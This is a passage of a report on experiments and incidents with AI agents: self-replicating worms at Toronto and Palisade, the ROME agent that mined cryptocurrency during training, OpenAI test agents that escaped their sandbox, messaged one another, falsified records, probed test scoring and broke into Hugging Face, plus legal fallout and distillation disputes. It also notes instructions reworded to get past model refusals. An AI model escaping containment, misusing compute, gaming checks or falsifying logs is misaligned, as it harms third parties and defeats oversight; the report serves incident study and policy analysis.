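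Measured against these rules, the Toronto statement covers precautions thoroughly but gives less reasoning for the decision to do and publish the research. Its one justification for both is that society needs scientific evidence about the threat, and it concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks without estimating either. Papernot, who started and supervised the project, also wrote the statement, which is normal in the field. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) reports that critics often find the ethical reasoning in security papers insufficient, and this practice probably explains some of that weakness. The guide's explanation is that authors may not be aware of what their work could lead to, but even an author who is fully aware has an interest in concluding that the work is justified.

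### Palisade Research's test in four countries

Less than four weeks before the Toronto preprint, Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies the risks of AI, published a similar experiment that it had handled very differently. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes agents told to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a language model there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on one data-centre processor, copied itself in 16 of 48 runs (33%). Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from Anthropic, had no access to its own weights, so it copied those of a Qwen model instead and succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%). Both percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. With those included, they fall to 27% and 73%.

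The group carried out more than 1,000 runs, nearly all in software containers on isolated networks. To test whether the result would hold outside the laboratory, it rented four machines from cloud companies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. A researcher gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. The model copied itself to the other three, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then ended the test. The last copy was running normally and could have attacked further targets.

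These machines had public internet addresses, and Air and colleagues describe no barrier around them like those in Toronto. Containment therefore seems to have depended on the agent's instructions, which named its next target, and on the researchers' ability to switch off the machines. The Toronto team would not have relied on instructions, because it assumed the agent might alter anything within its reach. The danger of an escape was probably small, because a copy needed a server with a powerful processor and plenty of free storage, few such servers are open to the internet, and Air's group had not built its agents to search for them.

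The cloud companies that owned the machines could have refused to allow the study, as could Anthropic and OpenAI, which hosted some of the models. In the main text of their paper, Air and colleagues do not mention asking any of these companies, and they report no ethics review or advance notice to a government. As a non-profit, Palisade had no university offices to consult. It published the study on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so no conference's rules applied at that point. It also put its software, its instructions to the agents and records of the runs online for anyone to use.

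Palisade's experiment took place in four countries, but there is no sign that it broke any rules, and no one has reported that it needed a permit from any of the four governments. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Palisade warned that shutting down a rogue agent across borders would be a jurisdictional nightmare.

The most frequent objections came from the models. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of its first 124 runs, and the Qwen models often described the task as unauthorised access. Nobody is obliged to respect a model's refusal. The researchers recorded the refusals and found that differently worded instructions could avoid them.

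Some of the difference between the two groups is reasonable. Palisade used general-purpose tools against simple targets of its own design, so its code would help a criminal less than a purpose-built worm would. But Palisade made that judgement alone and did not explain it in its paper, while outsiders can at least read the Toronto team's reasons and disagree with them.

The large developers' own safety policies would not have filled the gap, because they bind only the companies that write them. Air and colleagues also point out that the two best-known policies have become less strict about replication. Anthropic once treated the ability to replicate as a trigger for stronger safeguards but stopped doing so in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

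### Experts who thought the claims too large

Palisade's paper ends with the sentence "Autonomous self-replication is no longer hypothetical", which Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) quoted near the top. Several security specialists thought the sentence overstated what the experiment had shown. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security expert, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in remarks to The Guardian, reported in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He valued the research but expected a much less frightening result on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

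The largest Qwen model would also be hard to copy unnoticed, because it takes up about 119 gigabytes and moving that much data across a monitored network would look suspicious. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said the agents had carried out "fairly standard" intrusion tasks. He worried more about criminals using agents to speed up ordinary attacks than about a model spreading across the internet. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called the result "a worm with a planner attached".

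The Toronto paper calls its worm a fundamentally new threat. Trevor Horwitz, security chief at TrustNet, told TechTarget that it grew out of familiar problems such as automated malware and poorly segmented networks. He also thought that real networks, with their old systems and inconsistent settings, would be harder to cross than a laboratory network.

Both groups concede most of this in their papers. Air and colleagues write that finding suitable servers would probably be the main difficulty outside the laboratory, and neither study shows that a model would try to spread without being told to. The critics are right about the present danger, but they have less of an answer to the rise in success rates, which Casanova-Mazet considered the new part of Palisade's study. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and the version released nine months later succeeded in 81% on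 the same task.

### Warning defenders and informing attackers

Papernot defends publishing by arguing that attackers are already working on such programs. In the University of Toronto's announcement, he said his team had to understand the threat "before bad actors figured it out for themselves". Mike Wilkes, security chief at the company Aikido, told TechTarget that if a defender had thought of the idea, some attacker must have begun to build it. This is plausible, but the same argument would justify publishing almost anything, and neither man offered public evidence of a criminal AI worm.

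A better argument is that the experiment revealed a threat earlier tests had missed. Britain's AISI measures the component skills of replication separately, using 86 tasks, which is safer because nobody has to assemble a working worm. But Guan and colleagues note that previous assessments had dismissed small open-weight models as too weak to pose a serious threat of this kind, and their complete system contradicted that. Any governments relying on those assessments needed the correction. The team could perhaps have told them privately, but companies and hospitals also run networks, and no government could have briefed them all in secret.

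Security researchers normally balance these interests through staged disclosure. They tell the maker of a faulty product first, wait for a repair, and then publish. USENIX expects authors to report a flaw as soon as they find it. This procedure doesn't suit the Toronto worm well, because the weaknesses the worm used were already public, so no maker had a new flaw to repair, and the model's developer could not recall the model. The team notified the Canadian government in advance, which may have improved how it published but could not produce a repair for everyone to install.

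However, the paper may help attackers most by showing that such a worm works at all. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could use their methods, so they left out the details. They still had to report that a free model on one processor is enough, because that was the point of the paper. An attacker who reads it knows that the effort is worthwhile, although building such a worm still takes considerable skill.

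Palisade's earlier release weakens both this objection to the Toronto paper and the case for the Toronto team's caution. By 2 June anyone could download a working demonstration of a model that breaks into a server and copies itself, so publishing a second, censored account added little to what attackers knew. Restricting the Toronto code protected only the improvements specific to it. When every group sets its own terms of release, the most open group largely decides what becomes public. On balance, the Toronto team was probably right to publish the result and withhold the code, and Palisade could have made its case just as well without releasing its software.

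It is harder to tell whether defenders have used the warning. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Hackers’ new weapon could soon hide in your smart home* that Papernot's laboratory is working on countermeasures, and that Anthropic warned in October 2026 that AI could soon spread itself through household devices such as robot vacuums and smart fridges. Owners rarely update such devices, regardless of what researchers publish.

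In an AFP interview published by The Standard as *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, Papernot called for mandatory reporting of security incidents and an international body to set standards for training and containing models. He also wanted developers to test new models offline before connecting them to the internet. Palisade could argue that it did this, since it ran its agents on isolated networks before it rented the four machines. Such a rule would also need a condition for when an experiment may move onto the open internet, and someone other than the researchers to decide whether they have met it.

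## ROME and the Hugging Face breach: experimental agents that left their test environments

Papernot's proposal would require someone to decide when an experimental agent may move onto the open internet. In two other experiments, agents reached outside machines without anyone deciding that they should. In one, a fairly small agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba did little known damage. In the other, at OpenAI, agents running on much stronger models broke into Hugging Face, the company that had once hosted GPT-4chan. No person seems to have intended the break-in, and lawyers are still arguing about who is responsible for it.

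### Mining on the training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025), the Alibaba-affiliated team's technical report, describes ROME, an experimental agent that writes code and works at a command line. The team built ROME, which has about 30 billion parameters, by further training a model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on about 800 billion tokens. If ROME uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, like the Qwen3 model of that size, this stage took roughly 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹¹), or 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, slightly less than Puro-2B. In the team's own tests, ROME performed nearly as well as some models with more than 100 billion parameters.

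The trouble came during reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the training software adjusts the agent's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. ROME did its tasks in sandboxes, isolated environments where an agent can run code without affecting anything else. The team's sandbox software was supposed to control each sandbox's network access.

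Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated the alerts as an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network or an intruder, but the violations returned at irregular times over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records, the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started this traffic, though it had not been told to in any task.

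In one case, the agent opened a connection from a cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone bypass the barriers against incoming traffic. It also mined cryptocurrency on processors the team had set aside for training.

Matching the timestamps is good evidence that the agent caused the traffic. The report doesn't give the number of violations, the amount of currency mined or the owner of the outside address. It also leaves the cause open, calling the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning that the tasks did not require. Bloch, in *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, a note for the law firm Allens, writes that the agent had worked out that more computing power would help it do its job. The report does not support this, because mining used processors that the training needed. A more ordinary explanation is that a score for finished work doesn't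 fall when an agent does something else on the side, so nothing in the training discouraged the mining.

The team responded mainly by changing what ROME learned. It sorted the bad behaviour into categories, such as harmful actions and disregard for set limits, and built a system that planted temptations in ordinary tasks. For instance, the easiest way to finish a code-editing task might be to alter protected system files. The team then generated examples of agents finishing such tasks safely and used them for further training. In its account of the incident, the team mentions no new barrier around the servers and no measurement of whether the training worked. It nevertheless released ROME as an open-source agent and used it in one of its own products.

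The warning came from the cloud provider, although the team's own software was supposed to control outgoing traffic. A group that rents its processors may get such a warning, but a hobbyist with two graphics cards at home has no cloud provider to send one.

### A routine test at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Most of the agents involved in the Hugging Face breach ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part, so neither was a small system.

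OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. The models refused fewer requests than the commercial versions, and the company had switched off the classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous activity. This was a sensible way to test the limits of the models' abilities, because a model that declines a task doesn't show whether it could do it. But it left isolation as the main protection for everyone outside the test. In its later technical report, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its commercial products would have identified the attack as unsafe. Bloch advises other companies to assess the new risks before weakening safeguards, even in a sandbox.

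The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software through a server inside OpenAI's research network that fetched it from outside. They found a previously unknown flaw in this server and used it to reach the internet. They also used the server to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work alone. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online by mistake, and used these and further flaws to enter the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data.

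The agents attacked Hugging Face to pass the test. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Some were impossible because the supposed weakness could not be exploited. Most of the agents had already obtained their flags by cheating. But they had concluded from the published paper about ExploitGym that a second check would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no second check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

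### Two months of warnings

The behaviour had begun in May, when OpenAI was still training the models. In one training run that month, an agent looking for a missing file used someone else's Hugging Face login.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note on the software server asking others for a file | Nothing recorded |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server | A research team noticed such activity around this time |
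| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported agents probing the internal network | Staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The server failed, and responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of it | Took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and repaired the known flaws |
| 7–8 July | Agents reached the internet again, a day after testing resumed | Nothing until 19 July |
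| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing; Hugging Face stopped the attack itself |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led to the agents | Stopped the test, told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

The decision of 27 June looks bad in hindsight but was less obviously wrong at the time, because an agent that is supposed to attack software will produce suspicious traffic even when it works as planned. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend. Two days earlier, responders had found a serious compromise of a server that the agents shared, and OpenAI went ahead after fixing the flaws it knew about. OpenAI says the people in charge of that response did not know about the agents' messages or understand why they mattered, although colleagues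 had seen them in May.

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI credited its own security team with the discovery, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a more precise account, which the technical report confirms. OpenAI's staff noticed strange activity on the company's systems, found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some while responding to the attack. OpenAI had therefore detected its agents' misbehaviour on its own systems, 54 days after they first reached the internet, but it needed Hugging Face's help to find out what they had done elsewhere.

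Bloch recounts that Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked their questions because the questions looked like requests for help with hacking. The staff then switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. Rules restricting open-weight models would have to allow this kind of use.

### What the outside investigators could examine

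OpenAI invited two organisations to study the agents' behaviour: METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrustworthy models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, a small percentage of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these tests.

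The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, far too many to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI programs, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the records they checked contained entries that agents had falsified, though only on a small scale. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators write that, apart from the exceptions they point out, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

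The agreed period for the investigation began on 26 June, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to the week from 7 to 13 July. Nearly all the records they read came from that week. The investigation did not cover the incidents during training or OpenAI's handling of the whole affair. The numbers are therefore fairly trustworthy, but the investigation did not examine what staff knew in May and June, which may matter most to a court.

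METR has since proposed fuller investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that outsiders would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned remedies dealt with the cause, which could take weeks or months. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, wanted companies to give investigators the access that the American transport safety board has after a plane crash, and thought legislators should consider compelling them after serious incidents if they would not do so voluntarily. The suggestion has merit because air accident investigators don't need an invitation from the airline, whereas METR admits that worry about discouraging future invitations from companies affected its judgement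 about how to edit the report.

### Why the isolation failed

OpenAI's sandboxes had one deliberate opening, a server that fetched software and could reach the internet. An agent that gained enough control over that server could reach the internet too. The Toronto team's substitute service held only saved files and had other barriers behind it, so a flaw in it would not by itself have let the worm out.

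The Toronto arrangement would have been inconvenient for OpenAI, which ran very large numbers of agents on tasks that needed different software. OpenAI writes that it balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. One lesson in its technical report is that security measures should be independent of one another, a principle the Toronto team had already applied on a university budget.

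The falsified records point to another weakness, which the Toronto researchers had avoided by not relying on their worm's own logs.

Poor isolation during training may also have made the later escape more likely. The research model was in training while agents could still pass messages and reach the internet through the server. In one of the training runs behind it, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training rewarded some of this. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more inclined to do the same in the July tests. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that the escape was as much a failure of alignment as of security. ROME's misconduct also appeared during reinforcement learning. If a developer isolates an agent carefully for its final test but loosely during training, the agent may already have practised escaping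 before the test begins.

After the breach, OpenAI removed the software server from the research environment, shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights. It also promised to isolate its tests more strictly and greatly expand automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. None of these measures requires anyone outside the company to approve future tests.

### What OpenAI had approved

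OpenAI owned the models and computers and employed the people who ran the test, which it calls routine, so the company had authorised the experiment. In its accounts, OpenAI mentions internal safety committees that would examine the incident afterwards, but no outside review beforehand, and there is no sign that any rule required one. The test involved no human subjects, so an ethics board had no role. It is debatable whether the European Union's AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

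The test was unreviewed, and the intrusion was unauthorised. OpenAI could permit its agents to attack programs in its own laboratory, but only Hugging Face could permit them to enter Hugging Face's servers, and nobody had asked it. The agents exceeded their approval without any employee deciding that they should. Similarly, ROME's team had approved the training but not the mining.

An outside reviewer might have missed the flaw in the server, as OpenAI's own experts did, but would have been more useful in early July. Without a deadline to meet, the reviewer could have asked how the agents had gained control of the server and what else they had reached, and withheld permission to resume until OpenAI had the answers.

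Smaller groups may soon face the same decision with less money for security. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and anyone who downloads an open-source model can give it a difficult hacking test.

### A crime that needs a person and an intention

The usual offences in English law are hard to apply to AI agents. In July 2026 an article on Mondaq, a website that publishes lawyers' notes, considered what would have happened if OpenAI's agents had broken into a British company. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence for a "person" to secure unauthorised access to a computer. English law does not treat an AI system as a person, so an agent cannot commit the offence. Many offences also require intention, which, according to the article, a computer cannot have.

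The article also says that laws such as the Act therefore won't apply, which is too broad. OpenAI is a legal person, and so is each of its employees. Somebody who told an agent to break into Hugging Face would be using it as a tool, much as earlier hackers used scripts. Under the Act's basic offence, a prosecutor must prove that someone caused a computer to perform a function, intended to secure access to a program or data, and knew that the access was unauthorised. OpenAI's staff caused a computer to perform a function when they launched the agents. They also intended the agents to break into a set of test programs, but they were entitled to attack those programs.

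A prosecutor might argue that the staff must have known what would happen. English juries may infer intention when a person foresaw a result as virtually certain, but even a reckless tester usually foresees much less than that. The agents' written reasoning looks more damaging, because one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued towards its goal. That sentence in a human hacker's diary would be excellent evidence of knowledge, but English law has no established rule that treats a program's reasoning as the knowledge of the company that runs it.

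The criminal law therefore has a gap for intrusions that nobody intended, which protects careless hobbyists as well as OpenAI. Parliament could close it by making people liable for whatever their agents do, just as English law already makes the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the harm it does, even if the keeper took every care. This would give every experimenter a strong reason to isolate agents properly, and victims would not have to prove what happened inside a laboratory. But it would also punish a careful team whose precautions failed because of an unknown flaw. Strict liability therefore seems reasonable when the penalty is compensating the victim, but much harder to defend when it is prison.

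### Negligence and contract

A negligence claim doesn't require intention. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused foreseeable harm. The Mondaq article describes a difficulty with foreseeability. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, so perhaps nobody could have foreseen this first escape. But OpenAI also expected similar incidents to become more common, which means everyone should foresee another.

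OpenAI's timeline, published after the article, weakens this defence considerably. By the end of May, agents had reached the internet against the rules and used other people's Hugging Face logins, and by early July they had taken over an internal server. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the May logins with the later attack. Even if the logins did not cause the attack, they show the kind of thing its agents were likely to do. It is also a poor defence that the right people had not heard about the warnings, because a court would ask what a reasonably careful company would have known.

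Hugging Face might still find it hard to recover much in England, where courts seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. A company that spends a fortnight investigating an intrusion mostly loses money and staff time. Hugging Face has also shown little interest in suing. It has worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and OpenAI has admitted it to a programme that gives defenders special access to OpenAI's models.

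A contract claim is in some ways simpler, because someone who breaks a contract is usually liable whether or not they meant to. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so the two companies presumably had an agreement, and much would depend on its wording. The users whose logins the agents took had agreements with Hugging Face, but these would not normally entitle them to sue OpenAI, because a contract binds only those who made it.

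The most important contract for a small experiment is often the one with its cloud provider. These agreements commonly make customers responsible for everything that runs under their accounts, and often forbid cryptocurrency mining and attacks on other people's machines. An independent researcher whose agent behaved like ROME could lose the account the same day, even if nobody had broken the law. Cloud providers therefore have considerable power over unreviewed experiments, if they notice what is happening.

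### Regulators and state governments

In August 2026 a group of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI without waiting for Hugging Face to complain. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly describes the research model as one that the company had "released". The mistake matters because rules about products on sale would not have covered a model that existed only in a laboratory.

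LASST, a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). This argument treats the agents' acts as the company's own, which avoids the problem of intention. The group wants a court order to prevent another such hack, while OpenAI considers the suit without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

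The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed the next day that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about their safety incidents. Each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC also asked for marketing material and privacy policies, which suggests it is looking for differences between what the companies promised and what they did. The FTC can punish a company for misleading the public about its precautions, but it would have a much weaker case against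 a hobbyist who had made no promises.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the whole community. In the complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges that the company made misleading statements about safety. A court can find a business practice unfair under California law without proof that anybody meant harm, so the state avoids the problem of intent that arises under the Computer Misuse Act.

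According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. This reply has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their systems broke into places they had no permission to enter. But a company usually cannot excuse its own carelessness by showing that its competitors were careless too.

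IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI itself reported the 80 losses of control and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the two named defendants would pay at most $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total would be far higher if each person who read a misleading statement counted as a separate violation. An order restricting how OpenAI may run its tests would probably matter more than either penalty.

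The nuisance claim requires the court to weigh the danger of unsafe testing against its value to society. OpenAI's best argument is that somebody has to find out what these models can do before the public gets them, and that fear of lawsuits might discourage developers from testing. The state can answer that it objects to how OpenAI ran the test, and that OpenAI could have learned the same things with better isolation. On the published evidence, the state has the stronger argument, though no court had ruled on any of its claims when it sued.

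### When one person breaks a rule

Accountability is much simpler when a company can blame a particular person, as a case at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, shows. In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for what it called malicious interference with the training runs of a research project. It informed the intern's university and industry associations. It also denied online rumours that the interference had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. In November Chinese media reported that ByteDance had sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

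If ByteDance's account is right, the conduct was plainly unauthorised, because an identifiable person had permission to use the computers for one purpose and used them for another. The employer already had the remedies it needed, and a new law on AI experiments would have added nothing. Other companies could usefully check which staff can alter a colleague's training run and how soon anyone would notice.

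ROME harmed its owners in a similar way, by taking processors away from the training they were meant for. But the team had nobody to dismiss or sue, so it could only retrain the agent and absorb the cost. At OpenAI, people did make decisions that contributed to the breach, such as the advice on 27 June to let the test continue. The employee who gave that advice seems to have had the authority to do so, and OpenAI has not accused anyone of breaking a rule. Dismissing that employee would not have changed the server, the training or the poor communication between teams.

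### Agents that might train other models

An agent with access to processors could in principle go beyond mining and train or modify another model without permission. The published accounts of ROME and the Hugging Face breach do not describe this. ROME diverted computing power from training, while OpenAI's agents shared tools and credentials but are not reported to have built a new model. In the Toronto and Palisade experiments, agents copied existing weights because the researchers had told them to.

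This is weak evidence about what may have happened in other laboratories. OpenAI took about a week to recognise a conspicuous intrusion by hundreds of its own agents, and an unauthorised training job would be much harder to notice. Fine-tuning a small model takes a single processor, and on a large research cluster the job would look like thousands of legitimate ones.

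## Distillation: small models made from a larger model's answers

In distillation, a smaller model learns from the answers of a larger one. The larger model's owner may have forbidden its customers to use the answers this way, so a developer who owns the computers and obeys their employer can still be training a model on material that another company wants to control. The disputes of 2026 mostly concern large commercial rivals, but the same terms apply to a student who pays for access.

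### How a small model learns from a larger one

Suppose a railway company wants a small model that can explain its ticket rules. Its developers write 2,000 questions, such as "You cancelled my train. Can I travel tomorrow instead?" They send each question to a larger model and save the answer. After discarding the bad answers, they fine-tune the small model on the remaining pairs. As in pretraining, the small model predicts the saved answer one token at a time, and its error at each token is:

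error = −ln(probability that the small model gave to the token in the saved answer)

If the saved answer begins with "Yes" and the small model gave that word a probability of 20%, the error is 1.61. When training raises the probability to 80%, the error falls to 0.22. After many such corrections, the small model answers new questions about tickets much as the larger one would, with similar mistakes.

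The larger model's owner can also train the small model on the probabilities the larger model gave to each possible word. A customer usually sees only the word the model chose, but the owner can see that it gave "Yes" a probability of 70%, "Usually" 25% and "No" 5%. Training the small model to match all three numbers teaches it that "Usually" would have been a reasonable start and "No" a poor one. Neither method copies the larger model's weights.

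Large models are expensive to run, so their makers often distil them into smaller ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as routine among the leading laboratories, which sell the smaller versions at lower prices. A company that distils its own model does not need permission from another model's owner.

### Stanford's Alpaca

In March 2023 a Stanford group showed in *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) how cheaply outsiders could do the same. They started from LLaMA 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that Meta had recently released under a non-commercial licence. They gave 175 instructions and answers written by people as examples to text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's hosted models, and used it to produce a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, for which they paid OpenAI less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on this set took three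 hours on eight data-centre processors and cost less than $100.

The five students on the team then compared answers from the two models without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test covered everyday requests such as writing emails and social media posts, so it doesn't show that Alpaca had acquired everything the larger model knew. For example, Alpaca said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

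Both Meta and OpenAI had set conditions, and OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models. The group restricted Alpaca to academic research and asked Meta for guidance before releasing the weights, but it mentions no similar request to OpenAI. Whether a free research model competes with a commercial one is debatable. The group also put its 52,000 examples online, where a company could download them without agreeing to OpenAI's terms.

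The group opened a public demo with a content filter and a watermark on the answers, but later withdrew it because of hosting costs and the inadequacy of the filters, adding that the demo had mostly served its purpose. It did not mention a complaint from either company. Percy Liang, one of the authors, had circulated the statement against GPT-4chan nine months earlier. Unlike Kilcher, the Stanford group published its reasons for the release. One was that the recipe was so simple that publishing the data and code added little risk, a judgement the group made itself, as Kilcher had.

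### Anthropic's accusations against rival laboratories

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on answers from Claude, its family of hosted models. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in a June letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic made larger claims in September, reported in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. That month, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made their own accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

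| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot | over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | the largest campaign against Anthropic known at the time |
| September | Anthropic | Moonshot | over 23 million exchanges from May to July |
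| September | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI | billions of tokens since at least late 2024 |

The alleged exchanges number about three times Alpaca's 52,000 training examples for DeepSeek and about 250 times for MiniMax. But these counts don't show how much the exchanges improved the companies' models, because an exchange is not necessarily a training example. An agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one programming task, and a developer may discard many of the answers.

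The counts of exchanges, the number of fraudulent accounts and the link to each company in February are Anthropic's own claims, and it did not publish records that an outsider could check. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, and that unnamed industry partners had in some cases seen the same actors.

OpenAI also reported an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In one November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them and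 made 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's models. These documents show that distillation is common and often done openly, but they can't confirm that anybody used 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The evidence about Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, is also inconclusive. In July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said that Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's model Fable. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests distillation, but K3 could also have picked up the name from the many conversations with Claude on the internet. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s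 Kimi K3*, reports that several researchers complained that there was no evidence for the White House's charge.

Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from its architecture, not from distillation. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by 25 June. DeepSeek and MiniMax do not seem to have replied publicly. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* reports that China's commerce ministry said the American agencies' charges had no basis in fact or law. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, told the Global Times that the whole industry used distillation and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accused SenseTime too in September.

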